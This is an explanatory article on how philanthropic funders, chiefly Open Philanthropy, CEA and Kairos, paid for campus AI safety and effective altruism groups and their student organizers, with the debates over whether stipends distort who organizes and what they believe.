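# Paying student organizers: how philanthropy funded campus AI safety groups

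## What campus AI safety groups do and who pays for them

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Since about 2021, students at a growing number of universities have run AI safety clubs. The clubs teach newcomers the main arguments and some of the research, and try to steer their most enthusiastic members towards jobs in the field.

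Campus AI safety groups get most of their money from philanthropic funders outside the university. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These funders have covered food, books, retreats and sometimes offices, and for several years they also paid many of the students who ran the groups. The practice of paying organizers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. EA had a network of student groups before AI safety did. People disagree about whether paying students to recruit other students makes the groups better or changes who organizes and what they believe, and it could do both.

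### A term in an AI safety group

Most groups start with an introductory reading group. Organizers often call it a fellowship, though the term doesn't imply pay here. The usual curriculum in the early years was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, first compiled in January 2021. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) *AI safety university groups* (2022), a guide for would-be organizers, describes the standard format, in which four to six participants and a facilitator meet for an hour and a half each week after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home. The topics run from machine learning basics through ways of supervising AI systems to careers.

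The Harvard AI Safety Team, which students founded in spring 2022, replaced homework with reading during meetings. Its members met for two hours on Monday evenings, ate dinner together and spent about half the time reading in silence. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) credits this format with better attendance and discussions, since everyone had done the reading. MIT AI Alignment now uses much the same format. According to the group's *Get Involved*, its autumn 2026 reading group runs for eight weeks in sections of about ten, with two facilitators, dinner and no outside work. Weekly dinners for every section are the most obvious reason a reading group needs a budget.

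People who finish the introduction can usually go on to more demanding activities: weekly discussions of new papers, small meetings with visiting researchers, mentored research projects, or a programming bootcamp in the holidays. The MIT and Harvard groups also hold a joint weekend retreat every semester.

The fullest account of a single term comes from these two groups. In autumn 2022, by the count in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), they

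- drew over 230 applicants to the introductory programme and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly reading groups, with about 60 still attending when the organizers wrote;
- paired 20 students with research mentors;
- ran two retreats, which 85 different people attended;
- opened an office at Harvard.

All this took more than a dozen organizers, each giving over ten hours a week, and several worked nearly full time. That is at least 120 hours a week, or three full-time jobs. Ordinary clubs sometimes take that much student labour too (a daily newspaper surely does), but the workload helps explain why pay came up.

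The Harvard and MIT groups are unusual. The 2022 guide suggests that a busy student could just advertise another group's online course to computer science students, which might take a couple of hours. Even the leading groups were not huge at first. Nyandoro, in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* (2023), put the Harvard team at 35 members, with roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. MIT AI Alignment now counts more than 300 active members and offers those admitted as full members free computing power and a 24-hour office.

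### How ordinary student clubs pay their way

Students who run ordinary clubs are almost always volunteers. Some British and Australian student unions pay their elected officers, but those officers run the union rather than an individual club. Club money typically comes from a fee that students pay to the university, and a student committee has a large say in who gets it.

Harvard's student government gives clubs small sums. For its main funding round of autumn 2022, it had $157,500 to meet $505,530 in eligible requests from 143 clubs. The median club got $680 in that round and $649 in the spring round, according to Zurovec, Lubianski and colleagues' *Club Funding Report* for 2022–23. Harvard's EA club received $633.50 in the spring round, about a fifth of the amount the student treasurers had judged eligible. The report lists no grant to an AI safety group. *Harvard Undergraduate Association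 Requests Budget Increase as Club Funding Applications Surpass $1M* (Bandura, 2023) reported that the median was projected to fall to $490 the following autumn.

Club funding is limited at other universities as well as Harvard. William & Mary's *Student Fee Budget Allocations* show a charge of $98 per full-time student and grants that mostly range from tens of dollars to a few thousand. The only grant to the college's EA club in three years of listings is $216.25. Cooper (2025) reports in *CSP Grant Allocations for 2025/26* that clubs at Imperial College London asked their union for £1.1 million and got about £434,000. The most heavily subsidized club there received £172 per member. At MIT, requests for 2025–26 exceeded the available funds by so much that the funding council cut the vast majority of club budgets, according to the university's *Past Allocations Records*.

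Clubs also have to justify their funding requests. At MIT, a club submits a detailed budget and explains it, two members of the Student Group Funding Council review it, and the whole council votes, according to The Tech's *The Division of Student Life introduces the Student Group Funding Council* (2025).

An AI safety club funded by a foundation can easily fit within MIT's rules for student groups. Under the Association of Student Activities' *Operating Guidelines* (2026), MIT recognizes both "funded" groups, which get most of their money from student government, and "unfunded" ones, which rely on alumni, companies and other sources. Both kinds may use the university's name, book its classrooms and apply for office space. In return, current students must run the group, and its president and treasurer must be registered students.

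By 2025, the AI safety and similar groups that Open Philanthropy funded commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for group expenses, according to its *university group funding* (2025). The two Harvard medians add up to about $1,330. The comparison is rough because it sets requests against grants and leaves out whatever Harvard clubs raise from dues and sponsors. Grants can also understate what ordinary clubs want. Harvard's taekwondo club, for example, had $12,325 in eligible requests in spring 2023 and received $2,250. So it is normal for a student club to want a budget of several thousand dollars. The AI safety groups were unusual in having a funder likely to grant it, and more unusual still in having one that would pay the organizers.

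### The kinds of money

Arguments about "funding student groups" often run together payments that raise quite different issues. It helps to keep four of them apart.

- Stipends go to an organizer personally, for time spent on the group. Open Philanthropy generally paid them as individual grants, in a lump sum, and did not treat the recipients as employees or contractors.
- Group expenses cover what the group buys, such as food, books, room hire and retreats.
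- Premises means an office or other permanent workspace. One could count it as a group expense, but it costs far more than pizza and commits the group for longer.
- Full-time pay supports people, usually graduates, whose main job is organizing. Some draw a salary from a charity, while others live on a grant. By 2022 the student groups at Oxford and Cambridge both had help from full-time staff who had already graduated.

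Stipends for organizers have no real counterpart in ordinary clubs, which get modest help with expenses and sometimes a room. These stipends attract much of the criticism. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), which a former organizer of Columbia University's EA group wrote on leaving the movement, lists paying organizers among the practices that may do harm. That complaint comes from an EA group, so applying it to AI safety groups would require separate evidence.

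### Why AI safety groups split off from EA groups

Campus AI safety groups and EA groups were once hard to tell apart. The 2022 guide counted only 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA groups in total, and most of the 16 were EA clubs running an AI safety reading group on the side. By November 2022 the count had risen to about 30.

The Harvard founders started a separate club because a student can find AI safety interesting or urgent without accepting a general philosophy of doing good. A club focused on AI safety could therefore take in people with more varied motives. The founders pitched alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) as a fascinating technical problem as well as an important one.

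A year later there was some evidence that this worked. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run an EA group at Stanford and then helped set up the MIT group, compared the two approaches in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023; CB stands for community building). At MIT, AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of outreach, and the gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Jeyapragasan calls this evidence anecdotal. It covers one year at one university, though he thought the pattern was roughly similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. Public interest in AI was also rising fast that year, which would have helped any AI club attract applicants.

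Jeyapragasan gave two further reasons for the split. Scandals had damaged EA's name, above all the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and spending on organizers' salaries or offices looks less odd when a club does not present itself as charitable. FTX's collapse cannot explain how the split began, because the Harvard team started in spring 2022 and FTX failed that November, but it may well have sped up the split elsewhere.

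Not everyone wanted EA organizers to switch to AI safety groups. In a companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (2023), Jessica McCurdy pointed out that the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, very well resourced and based at top universities, so their results might not last or carry over to other campuses. McCurdy also thought that a good EA group organizer might be a mediocre AI safety group organizer, particularly without much technical knowledge.

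The two kinds of group remained financially linked after the split. Many of the same people ran both, and funders hoped both would lead more capable people to work on large risks. Open Philanthropy put groups on AI, pandemics, forecasting and effective altruism into a single programme under the heading of preventing global catastrophic risks.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, gets its money mainly from Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and from Tuna, his wife and a former journalist. By its own figures, it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the EA community among the areas it has funded. For most of its history its staff worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, but by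 2025 they were also advising many other donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives this as the main reason for the new name, and adds that people kept confusing Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports EA groups around the world. It has little or no endowment and has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for funding. The EA Infrastructure Fund pools donations from individuals and larger donors and makes grants to projects that build the EA movement, including student groups.

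The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the companies of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and had closed by the end of November.

Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024, tries to bring more people into AI safety and distributes money from other funders. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work for two years, including its work with student groups.

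Apart from the few months of the FTX Future Fund, much of the money behind these groups traces back to one couple's fortune. A change of main funder mostly changed who read the applications, set the terms and talked to the students. That can matter a good deal to an organizer, but it does not mean a second independent donor decided the groups were worth paying for.

The main funding role has passed through three organizations:

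- Until mid-2022, CEA ran the main pay scheme for organizers and also covered group expenses.
- From mid-2022 to July 2025, Open Philanthropy paid both through its University Organizer Fellowship and the programme's later versions. From 1 January 2025 it took no new applications from EA groups and directed them to CEA.
- Since July 2025, Kairos has funded most AI safety groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship. Open Philanthropy closed its own programme when it announced the handover, and Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, told EA groups to keep applying to CEA.

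## Up to early 2022: the case for paying people to organize on campus

Until 2018, volunteers ran EA's local groups. That February, CEA offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 to people building EA groups at universities and elsewhere (*Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*, 2018). It particularly wanted to help groups move from volunteers to full-time paid organizers. The default grant for a full-time organizer was $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses.

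CEA had considered paying organizers before and decided against it. The movement seemed too small for most groups to reach a critical mass, and anyone good enough to run an excellent group could probably do something else valuable. CEA also worried that paying the organizers of a mediocre group could block a better one later, because people rarely start a second EA group in a place that already has one. By 2018 the movement had grown, and some of the groups had impressed CEA's staff. EA also had more money than before but still lacked people for important jobs, and paying organizers might "turn money into talent".

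### The first grants

The first round produced 22 offers worth $623,000, or about $28,000 each. According to CEA (2018), 18 of them paid people to work on their EA groups. CEA spent more than planned, partly because the applicants were better than expected and partly because it had become less worried about indirect harm.

CEA judged the grants mainly by group members' careers. After the first year, it would count the members who had applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached an interview. In later years, it would count those who went to work in these areas. CEA recognized that organizers might push members towards jobs that didn't suit them, or stop questioning whether career changes were the right thing to work on.

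A commenter on CEA's announcement made a related complaint. CEA had based its list of priority roles on one from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within EA, and the commenter thought 80,000 Hours' list left out global poverty, animal welfare, mental health and climate change. The result, the commenter wrote, would be a movement in which "CEA will financially reward you if you accept their answer". CEA replied that its own list was already broader, and that it would probably count anyone working for an organization on 80,000 Hours' job board, which covered poverty and animal welfare. This answered the complaint about the list's scope, but organizers still had a financial reason to prefer some of their members' choices to others.

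In October 2019 CEA renewed its funding for the EA groups at Cambridge and Oxford, paying for the equivalent of about one and a half full-time organizers at each for a year. But CEA reported in *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) that it had raised slightly less than expected, and it planned only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants for the rest of the year.

Open Philanthropy's early grants funded other approaches. In December 2019 it gave Stanford $250,000, according to its *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction", planned to spend the money on student research and a speaker series, among other things. This was a fairly conventional grant, with the university's own teachers in charge of the money.

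Another $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, granted at an unclear date, supported the work of Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former Stanford organizer. He was to travel to several American universities, cover their EA groups' expenses, and pay organizers for time they spent running the groups or advising students. This was much closer to the later stipends, except that a fellow organizer handed out the money.

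By 2021 there was a third funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund. From that May, it assessed requests for organizer pay from groups outside the places that CEA had selected, according to its *May-August 2021* (2021). The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $84,000 to pay the equivalent of three full-time people for a year to develop programmes encouraging university students into high-impact careers. That came to $28,000 each, still well below a typical professional salary.

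### The Campus Specialist programme

In autumn 2021 CEA stopped offering Community Building Grants to university groups and offered jobs instead. (The grants continued for city and national groups. As the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* notes, CEA began moving their evaluation to EA Funds, the home of the EA Infrastructure Fund, in 2026.) A "Campus Specialist" would found and expand an EA centre at one of CEA's "focus universities", a short list of prestigious institutions. The terms were:

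- two years' employment at CEA, with a payment of six months' salary if CEA ended the job early for poor performance;
- a starting salary of $66,900 to $80,000 in the US, or £42,200 to £46,300 in the UK, for someone with no work experience;
- health insurance, a laptop and £2,000 for personal development;
- 30% of working hours for other projects, such as research or a start-up.

The bottom of the US range was nearly double the $35,000 that CEA had offered by default in 2018. Students who hadn't graduated could apply for paid internships, which were part-time during the academic year and could be full-time during a holiday or a semester off.

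Part of the reasoning was that organizers had fared badly under the earlier grants, for which CEA apologized. Grants lasted only a year, so organizers couldn't plan far ahead, and some feared losing both their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of standards they didn't understand. Others had only part-time funding and needed a second job. The role was also hard to explain to anyone outside EA. A proper salaried job would fix most of these problems, whether or not the salaries offered were the right size.

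Paid staff might also keep a group alive when its leaders graduated. CEA's example was Stanford, whose EA group was active in 2015 but went quiet in 2016 as people moved away. It had one active member for the next few years, and CEA thought the movement had probably lost several valuable people as a result. (Campus Specialists might leave after two years as well, of course, but CEA would then have a vacancy to fill.)

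CEA wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "Campus Centre" by 2024, each with an office, a full-time team and dozens of engaged students. Each centre would help at least eight people a year start a career working on what CEA considered the world's most important problems. AI safety was already part of the plan. One centre might run a bootcamp in AI safety and machine learning, while another trained future development economists.

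CEA told applicants that they could be managing a multi-million dollar budget within three years. A commenter from One for the World, a charity that also worked on campuses, put the implied total at $17 million to $54 million a year across 17 universities. The commenter liked the ambition but worried that CEA would dwarf every other organization on campus with an approach that had no track record, and that the approach might dominate even if it turned out to be mediocre.

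When asked about the budget, a member of CEA's team said that one group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year, and that CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million a year in 2025. Possible uses included scholarships, large retreats, a co-working space and salaries for a team of ten. Three million dollars is about 19 times what Harvard's student government had for all its clubs in its main funding round of autumn 2022.

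### The survey of 217 people

The main evidence CEA cited for all this was a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. It covered people doing or considering longtermist work, which aims mainly to improve the long-run future. Many of them worked on AI, biosecurity or building the EA movement.

Open Philanthropy asked its advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. It offered 242 of those people $200 to complete a very long questionnaire, and 217 did. Each respondent rated 34 possible influences, including organizations, books and local EA groups. An influence earned 1 point if the respondent said it had "slightly helped" them have a positive impact, 3 if it had "helped" and 10 if it had "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for hindrance. The staff also calculated a second version of the scores, which gave more weight to respondents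 whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers considered more valuable.

Respondents mentioned 66 groups, nearly all of them EA groups. According to Open Philanthropy, groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 44% of the points that went to groups, or 53% in the weighted version. On average, respondents had first heard of EA or similar ideas at age 20. So it was natural to conclude that the movement found its most valuable people at a few top universities, and that CEA should put staff there.

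But the 44% is a share of the credit given to groups, which was a modest part of the total. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* attributes 10% to 20% of all credit to groups and discussion platforms together, 60% to 70% to organizations, and 20% to 30% to books, articles and other writing. The four universities therefore got at most about a tenth of all the credit. When respondents named their biggest influences without a list to choose from, local groups came first or tied for first. When they were given a list, groups ranked fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. CEA quoted the first, more favorable result. Open Philanthropy recommended giving the measures about equal weight.

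There are deeper problems with using the survey to argue for paid organizers.

- Respondents were judging what had shaped their own lives, which is hard to do. Open Philanthropy, a likely source of future funding for many of them, could also see who had given which answers.
- Rose describes the data as primarily about success stories. Someone whom a pushy organizer had put off EA altogether would not have received an invitation.
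- The survey had no comparison group. It can't tell us how many similar people came from universities without an EA group, or would have found EA without one.
- The four leading groups were much older than some of the others, so they had had more time to influence people.
- Many of the respondents who credited a group had founded or run it. According to Open Philanthropy, some said that this was how the group had helped them. Running a group may therefore do more for the organizer than for the members.

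The survey also provides very little evidence about pay. Rose thought that most of the influences it captured dated from 2015 to 2018, but most of CEA's first grants to organizers started in October 2018. If anything, the results show what volunteers could do. The idea that paid organizers might achieve much more was a guess.

Commenters on CEA's launch announcement criticised the focus on top universities. They argued that large American state universities have plenty of exceptional students, especially in their honours colleges, and that CEA's list left out excellent universities in countries such as Canada, Australia and Switzerland. CEA replied that it also supported other groups, and that the focus universities received around half of its groups team's attention and less than half of its grant money.

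The most pointed criticism of CEA's reasoning was about whether organizing helps the organizer's career. Some people had told CEA that the work didn't build useful skills or credentials. CEA disagreed and listed five former student organizers who now had roles in the EA movement. A commenter objected that this confused correlation with causation. Many committed members of the movement had organized a group at some point, so naming a few successful ones proved little. Enthusiasm and hard work could easily lead a person both to organize a group and to get a good job in EA later. The commenter had done both and thought that organizing had hardly helped them get the job.

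CEA conceded that it should have been more careful and said it would edit the passage. The commenter supported the programme and objected only to this argument for it. But the same problem affects the survey, because the students who join an EA group and stay are probably the ones who were most likely to end up in such careers anyway.

### What CEA thought an organizer was worth

Some grantmakers in this area were very confident in the value of organizing. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for EA community building, told CEA that strong community builders should generally keep doing that work even if they could instead earn enough to donate over $500,000 a year. Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, guessed there was an 80% chance that students with the right skills, at a suitable university whose group was short of staff, should spend the equivalent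 of at least one full-time year organizing during their degree.

CEA also estimated the value of a specialist's work in dollars. It started with a rough figure from 80,000 Hours, that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year, where "value" presumably means benefit to the world. CEA then assumed that a specialist would help to produce ten "highly engaged" alumni in a year, and that each would create an extra $2 million of value every year for 40 years. After discounting future value at 20% a year, it valued one year of a specialist's work at around $80 million, before any adjustment for what would have happened otherwise.

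The arithmetic is roughly right. Ten alumni creating $2 million each make $20 million a year. If the first $20 million arrives in a year's time and the rest follows annually for 40 years, the present value in millions of dollars is

20 × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 100

If the alumni start a year later, the total falls to 100 ÷ 1.2, or about $83 million. CEA probably calculated it in a similar way, since it expected some delay before the alumni did their most valuable work.

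Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the $100 million calculation | Present value |
| --- | --- |
| Careers last 20 years instead of 40 | $97 million |
| Alumni start one year later | $83 million |
| Alumni start five years later | $40 million |
| Discount rate is 10% instead of 20% | $196 million |
| Each alumnus adds $1 million a year instead of $2 million | $50 million |
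| The specialist adds two alumni instead of ten | $20 million |

At such a high discount rate, the first ten years of a career supply 84% of its value, so the career's length hardly matters. Delay does matter a lot, and a first-year undergraduate could easily take five years to reach an important job. In the comments, CEA acknowledged that someone who expected AI to transform the world within five to ten years might reasonably think student outreach would have its effect too late.

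The total is proportional to the number of alumni and the value assigned to each, and both figures look generous. The $2 million per alumnus comes from an estimate for the most impactful roles, but CEA applied it to every highly engaged alumnus. CEA counted students as highly engaged if they understood EA, reasoned well and were taking significant steps such as making career plans, but many students with impressive plans at 21 end up doing something else.

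As for the ten alumni, CEA thought that top campuses were already producing eight to ten a year. A new specialist should get credit only for the increase, and should share that credit with everyone else who worked on the group. CEA expected that adjusting for counterfactuals would reduce the impact "several-fold", but still concluded that a specialist could create tens of millions of dollars of value a year. That holds if the reduction is fourfold, which leaves $20 million, but not if it is tenfold, which leaves $8 million.

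On CEA's figures, one extra alumnus is worth about $8 million. A specialist on the top starting salary of $80,000 a year could therefore justify that salary by producing one extra alumnus every hundred years, and a Campus Centre spending $3 million a year would need one every two or three years. This helps explain why funders didn't worry much about pay. But an estimate that would justify almost any salary isn't much help in deciding whether to pay $35,000 or $80,000, or whether a volunteer with a pizza budget would do nearly as well.

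### Why CEA closed the programme

CEA discontinued the Campus Specialist programme and its internships in 2022, less than a year after the launch. The head of its groups team blamed a lack of focus, as the team had been trying to serve advanced groups at the focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups at once. Requests for basic support at the focus universities more than tripled in a year. The team also spent so much time hiring that it had little left for visiting campuses or trying new ideas.

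CEA had designed the programme partly because organizers said they wanted more management and job security, but the weekly remote calls with a manager were less effective than expected. In a January 2022 CEA survey, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the usefulness of CEA's support at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of support from other organizations and funders at 5.1. Organizers of less established groups at focus universities rated both higher, at 4.8 and 5.4.

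These averages are not quite a fair comparison. CEA divided its own support into 13 items and everyone else's into eight, which may have lowered its scores, and it had designed some of its retreats for less experienced organizers. But the gap appeared in both surveys, and CEA took it as a reason to leave the work to others.

The earlier worry about entrenchment now also applied to CEA itself. CEA feared that by trying to cover every kind of group, it seemed to "own" the whole field, and it saw some evidence that it had discouraged others from experimenting at the focus universities. Still, it claimed some successes, including at least ten new part-time organizers at top universities who would not otherwise have been doing the work.

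The scores measured only how useful organizers found CEA's support. Nobody had tested whether salaried organizers sent more students into valuable careers than volunteers would. CEA said it was as excited as ever about organizing at top universities and that only the source of the money was changing. It told organizers who wanted funding for their time to apply to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship.

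## Spring 2022: the first objections to generous spending

In April 2022, members of the EA movement began arguing publicly about whether it was spending too freely, particularly on students. They were talking about EA groups, since very few separate AI safety groups existed yet. But the arguments were mostly about the effects of paying people to promote a cause, so many apply to AI safety groups too.

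Moskovitz, Tuna and Bankman-Fried had each pledged billions of dollars by then, and the change was easy to see on campus. Rosenfeld described it in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022), which appeared on the movement's online forum on 12 April. A few years earlier, Rosenfeld wrote, EA members had bonded over their discomfort at spending money in fancy restaurants when they could have given it to charity, but now EA groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners. Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile but worried about two side effects.

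### Rosenfeld's argument

One worry was how the spending looked. People had asked Rosenfeld whether transatlantic flights to a conference were really a good use of EA money, and whether anyone seriously believed that sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was the most effective way to spend it. Rosenfeld was now answering objections like these more often than objections to EA's ideas.

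Some of the complaints came from committed group members, and one came from a student who shared EA's aims and might otherwise have been more involved. So the spending could be driving away people who would have made good members. It could also be inviting bad press, and one careless funder would be enough to produce a headline that people remembered. It was also hard to explain why a movement with more money than it could spend well hadn't dealt with malaria.

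The other worry was that students would join without believing in EA's ideas. Being in EA used to usually mean giving away a lot of money and holding views that most people disliked, so most members had thought hard about it. By 2022 a student could join and get free dinners, retreats and flights.

Rosenfeld's example is a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to EA, and wants to get involved. The student learns that anyone who builds a longtermist group will be paid for their time, flown to conferences around the world and given whatever resources they can use. Rosenfeld called this "basically the best deal that any student society can currently offer", and asked how much time the student would then spend looking for flaws in longtermism, and how likely they would be to walk away if they weren't quite sure.

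Rosenfeld thought this was especially dangerous for longtermism, which had the most money of any part of EA, the most complicated philosophy and the least feedback about whether its projects worked. AI safety made up a large part of longtermist work.

The post's suggestions were modest. Groups could publish rough cost-benefit calculations for their retreats and giveaways. Funders could explain why an activity mattered instead of advertising that someone wanted to pay for it, and could make clear that a grant didn't require agreement. Organizers could book cheaper hotels.

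### Who takes the money, and what they come to believe

Rosenfeld's argument involves at least four mechanisms:

- selection, in which money attracts people who want money;
- motivated reasoning, in which paid people stop looking for flaws in the cause;
- signalling, in which listeners discount what a paid recruiter tells them;
- dependence, in which people who rely on a funder hesitate to criticize it.

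These can come apart. A completely sincere organizer might look mercenary, for example, and a cynical one might criticize funders freely.

A commenter called Ben Jamin thought university groups were already attracting a different kind of organizer. Some earlier organizers had worked long hours for no money and little recognition, but most of those Ben Jamin knew in 2022 wouldn't do the job for the minimum wage, even if they thought it was the most useful thing they could do. Ben Jamin trusted the typical newcomer less, but still thought the change was good on balance. Manuel Allgaier, who ran EA Germany, replied that organizing was still hard work that paid less than he and others like him could earn elsewhere. That is a good reply for full-time professionals, but it's less convincing for undergraduates, whose alternative is more likely to be a part-time job in the library.

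Pay can also improve the selection of organizers. Giving ten hours a week to a club is much easier for a student whose parents cover the rent, and Rosenfeld accepted that funding could open organizing to people from a wider range of backgrounds. Jan-Willem van Putten agreed, saying he knew of plenty of people from poorer families who hadn't pursued careers in EA because the wage gap and insecurity were too great. Another commenter pointed out that groups at elite universities got most of the attention, and that students at state schools and community colleges wouldn't hear about the opportunities. A stipend might let a poorer student at Harvard run a group but do nothing for a similar student at a community college.

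A stipend that roughly replaces the wages from a campus job mainly helps students who would otherwise need that job, but a much larger one will also attract students who don't care much about the cause.

Rosenfeld had less evidence for motivated reasoning. The post cites psychological research in which financial incentives altered people's moral judgements. Several organizers had also told Rosenfeld that they weren't convinced of longtermism but followed the money anyway, and Rosenfeld had heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, whether to pretend to be in EA for a free trip. The money had changed what these organizers worked on, which might be just as bad for the students they recruited, but it apparently hadn't changed their minds. Anecdotes probably can't settle whether money changed people's beliefs, because someone who had talked themselves into longtermism for the money wouldn't know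 it.

One commenter wrote that they were choosing between several ways to spend the summer, one of which paid £11,000 more than the others, and found it difficult not to let the money influence them. Larks, another commenter, replied that it should influence them, because high pay is evidence that donors think the work is important. Another commenter added that this evidence is only as reliable as the judgement of a few big grantmakers.

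Larks has a point about choosing between jobs, but paying organizers makes it harder to learn anything from what they believe. If students become longtermists partly because funders pay longtermists, then you learn little from a growing number of longtermist organizers that you couldn't have learned by asking the funders. Rosenfeld made a similar point. The grantmakers may have been careful enough for this not to matter, but then the movement was relying on the judgement of a few people, and it should at least recognize that.

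### How paid recruiters come across

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was put off by thrift rather than by spending. When Hubinger first encountered EA, its members seemed reluctant to spend money on retreats, student groups and salaries even though the cost-benefit analysis strongly favoured it. To Hubinger, this suggested that many of them were acting as they thought an altruistic person should, without working out what would do the most good. Ben West reported a similar reaction among job candidates, who more often asked why the salary wasn't far above market rates, if the work was so important, than why it was so high.

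Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said thrift had been useful as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, because people who don't care about others rarely live cheaply to give their money away. Todd didn't entirely regret losing the signal, since thrift had also led groups to skimp on things clearly worth buying, such as a bigger table at a student fair, and had put off people with dependents or low incomes. But Todd thought the movement needed a substitute signal, and suggested giving away 10% of one's income, focusing intensely on the top priority, or taking on ambitious projects that might well fail.

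None of these would obviously work for a student organizer. Ten per cent of a student's income is not much, and intense focus is fairly easy to fake for an hour and a half a week.

Hubinger and Rosenfeld were probably describing different people. Hubinger went on to join the field, and West's candidates had already applied for a job. Ryan Carey, another commenter, noted that EA's thrifty past had filtered out people who disliked thrift, so they were probably more common outside the movement than its members would guess. Rosenfeld was hearing from students, including some who were still deciding whether to get involved, and a student group has to persuade people like them.

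Some experimental evidence suggests that pay makes people less persuasive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Do-Gooders Makes Them Less Persuasive* describes a study in which Alixandra Barasch, Jonathan Berman and Deborah Small recruited 36 people at a fundraising event for a breast cancer organization and asked each to record a video appeal. They offered some of them $1 for every $10 that their video raised. Then 243 other people each watched one video and decided how much of a $3 bonus to donate. Viewers donated less after watching speakers who had been offered money, even though they did not know about the offer.

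A second study, in which college students promoted community-service organizations, had similar results, and viewers also rated the incentivized speakers as less sincere. But when the researchers offered to match the donations, so that the charity benefited and the speaker didn't, the speakers did as well as those with no incentive. *When Payment Undermines the Pitch* concludes that incentives do harm only when they suggest a selfish motive.

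If this carries over to student groups, hiding the stipend wouldn't solve the problem. But the speakers earned a commission on each donation, whereas a stipend usually stays the same however many people join. The speakers also had one short video to persuade a stranger to donate up to $3. Members of a reading group see their organizer every week for a term, so they have much longer to judge whether the organizer is sincere.

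Listeners can also be wrong about what pay implies. Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa found in *Motivation Purity Bias* that when people express an interest in external rewards, others assume they are less interested in the work itself, which biases selection decisions against them. An organizer who admits to needing the stipend may therefore seem less committed than a richer one who never mentions it.

### Criticizing the people who pay

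Rosenfeld suggested that people with EA funding might find it harder to publish a post like *Free-spending EA*, because they benefit from things as they are, could look hypocritical, and may feel that they are betraying the people who support them. The problem could grow as more of the movement came to rely on the money.

The post's reception was some evidence against this. Readers' votes gave it a score of 568, and Peter Wildeford, a well-known researcher in the movement, sent it to people at FTX, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and CEA. EA's funders had also started paying for criticism. But Rosenfeld's criticism was very friendly, and opened by calling EA spending "probably a very good thing overall". A student with a grant up for renewal might be more cautious about publishing something harsher.

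Six days after Rosenfeld's post, Lewars (2022) reported in the post *FTX/CEA* that several students felt something between anxiety and scorn about the money their own groups had received. All of them asked not to be named because they feared repercussions. Lewars admitted that this was anonymous hearsay, and nothing suggests that any funder had punished a critic. But fear of punishment can keep people who depend on a funder quiet, even if no one has been punished.

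One commenter on Rosenfeld's post worried that grantmakers and grantees socialized with each other. Another replied that several years of friendship tell you more about someone than a few interviews do. That may be true, but a student with a complaint about a grantmaker would then have to consider mutual friends as well as funding.

### Does pay make volunteers work less?

Paying organizers could also make them work less hard, even if they stayed sincere, open-minded, persuasive and outspoken. None of the four mechanisms covers this possibility, which psychologists and economists have studied for decades as "crowding out", in which a reward displaces the motivation people already had.

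In the best-known field experiment, reported in Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), pairs of Israeli pupils aged about 16 went door to door collecting for charity. This is closer to student organizing than most laboratory tasks are. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 working paper, *Pay Enough*, gives the result for every pair.

The experimenters divided 90 pairs of pupils into three groups of 30 pairs each. All the pupils heard a talk about the importance of the donations and learned that the organizers would publish how much each pair had collected. The first group got nothing else. The experimenters promised each pair in the second group 1% of what it collected, and each pair in the third group 10%. The amounts below are in shekels.

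| | No pay | 1% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collected | 239 | 154 | 219 |
| Pairs that collected nothing | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Pairs that collected under 100 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Average among pairs that collected 100 or more | 282 | 247 | 269 |
| Average of the top ten pairs | 439 | 316 | 408 |

A small payment seems to have been worse than none. When pairs received 1% of what they collected, the average pair earned about one and a half shekels, and nearly a third of pairs collected nothing. Raising the payment to 10% brought collections most of the way back up to the level of unpaid pairs.

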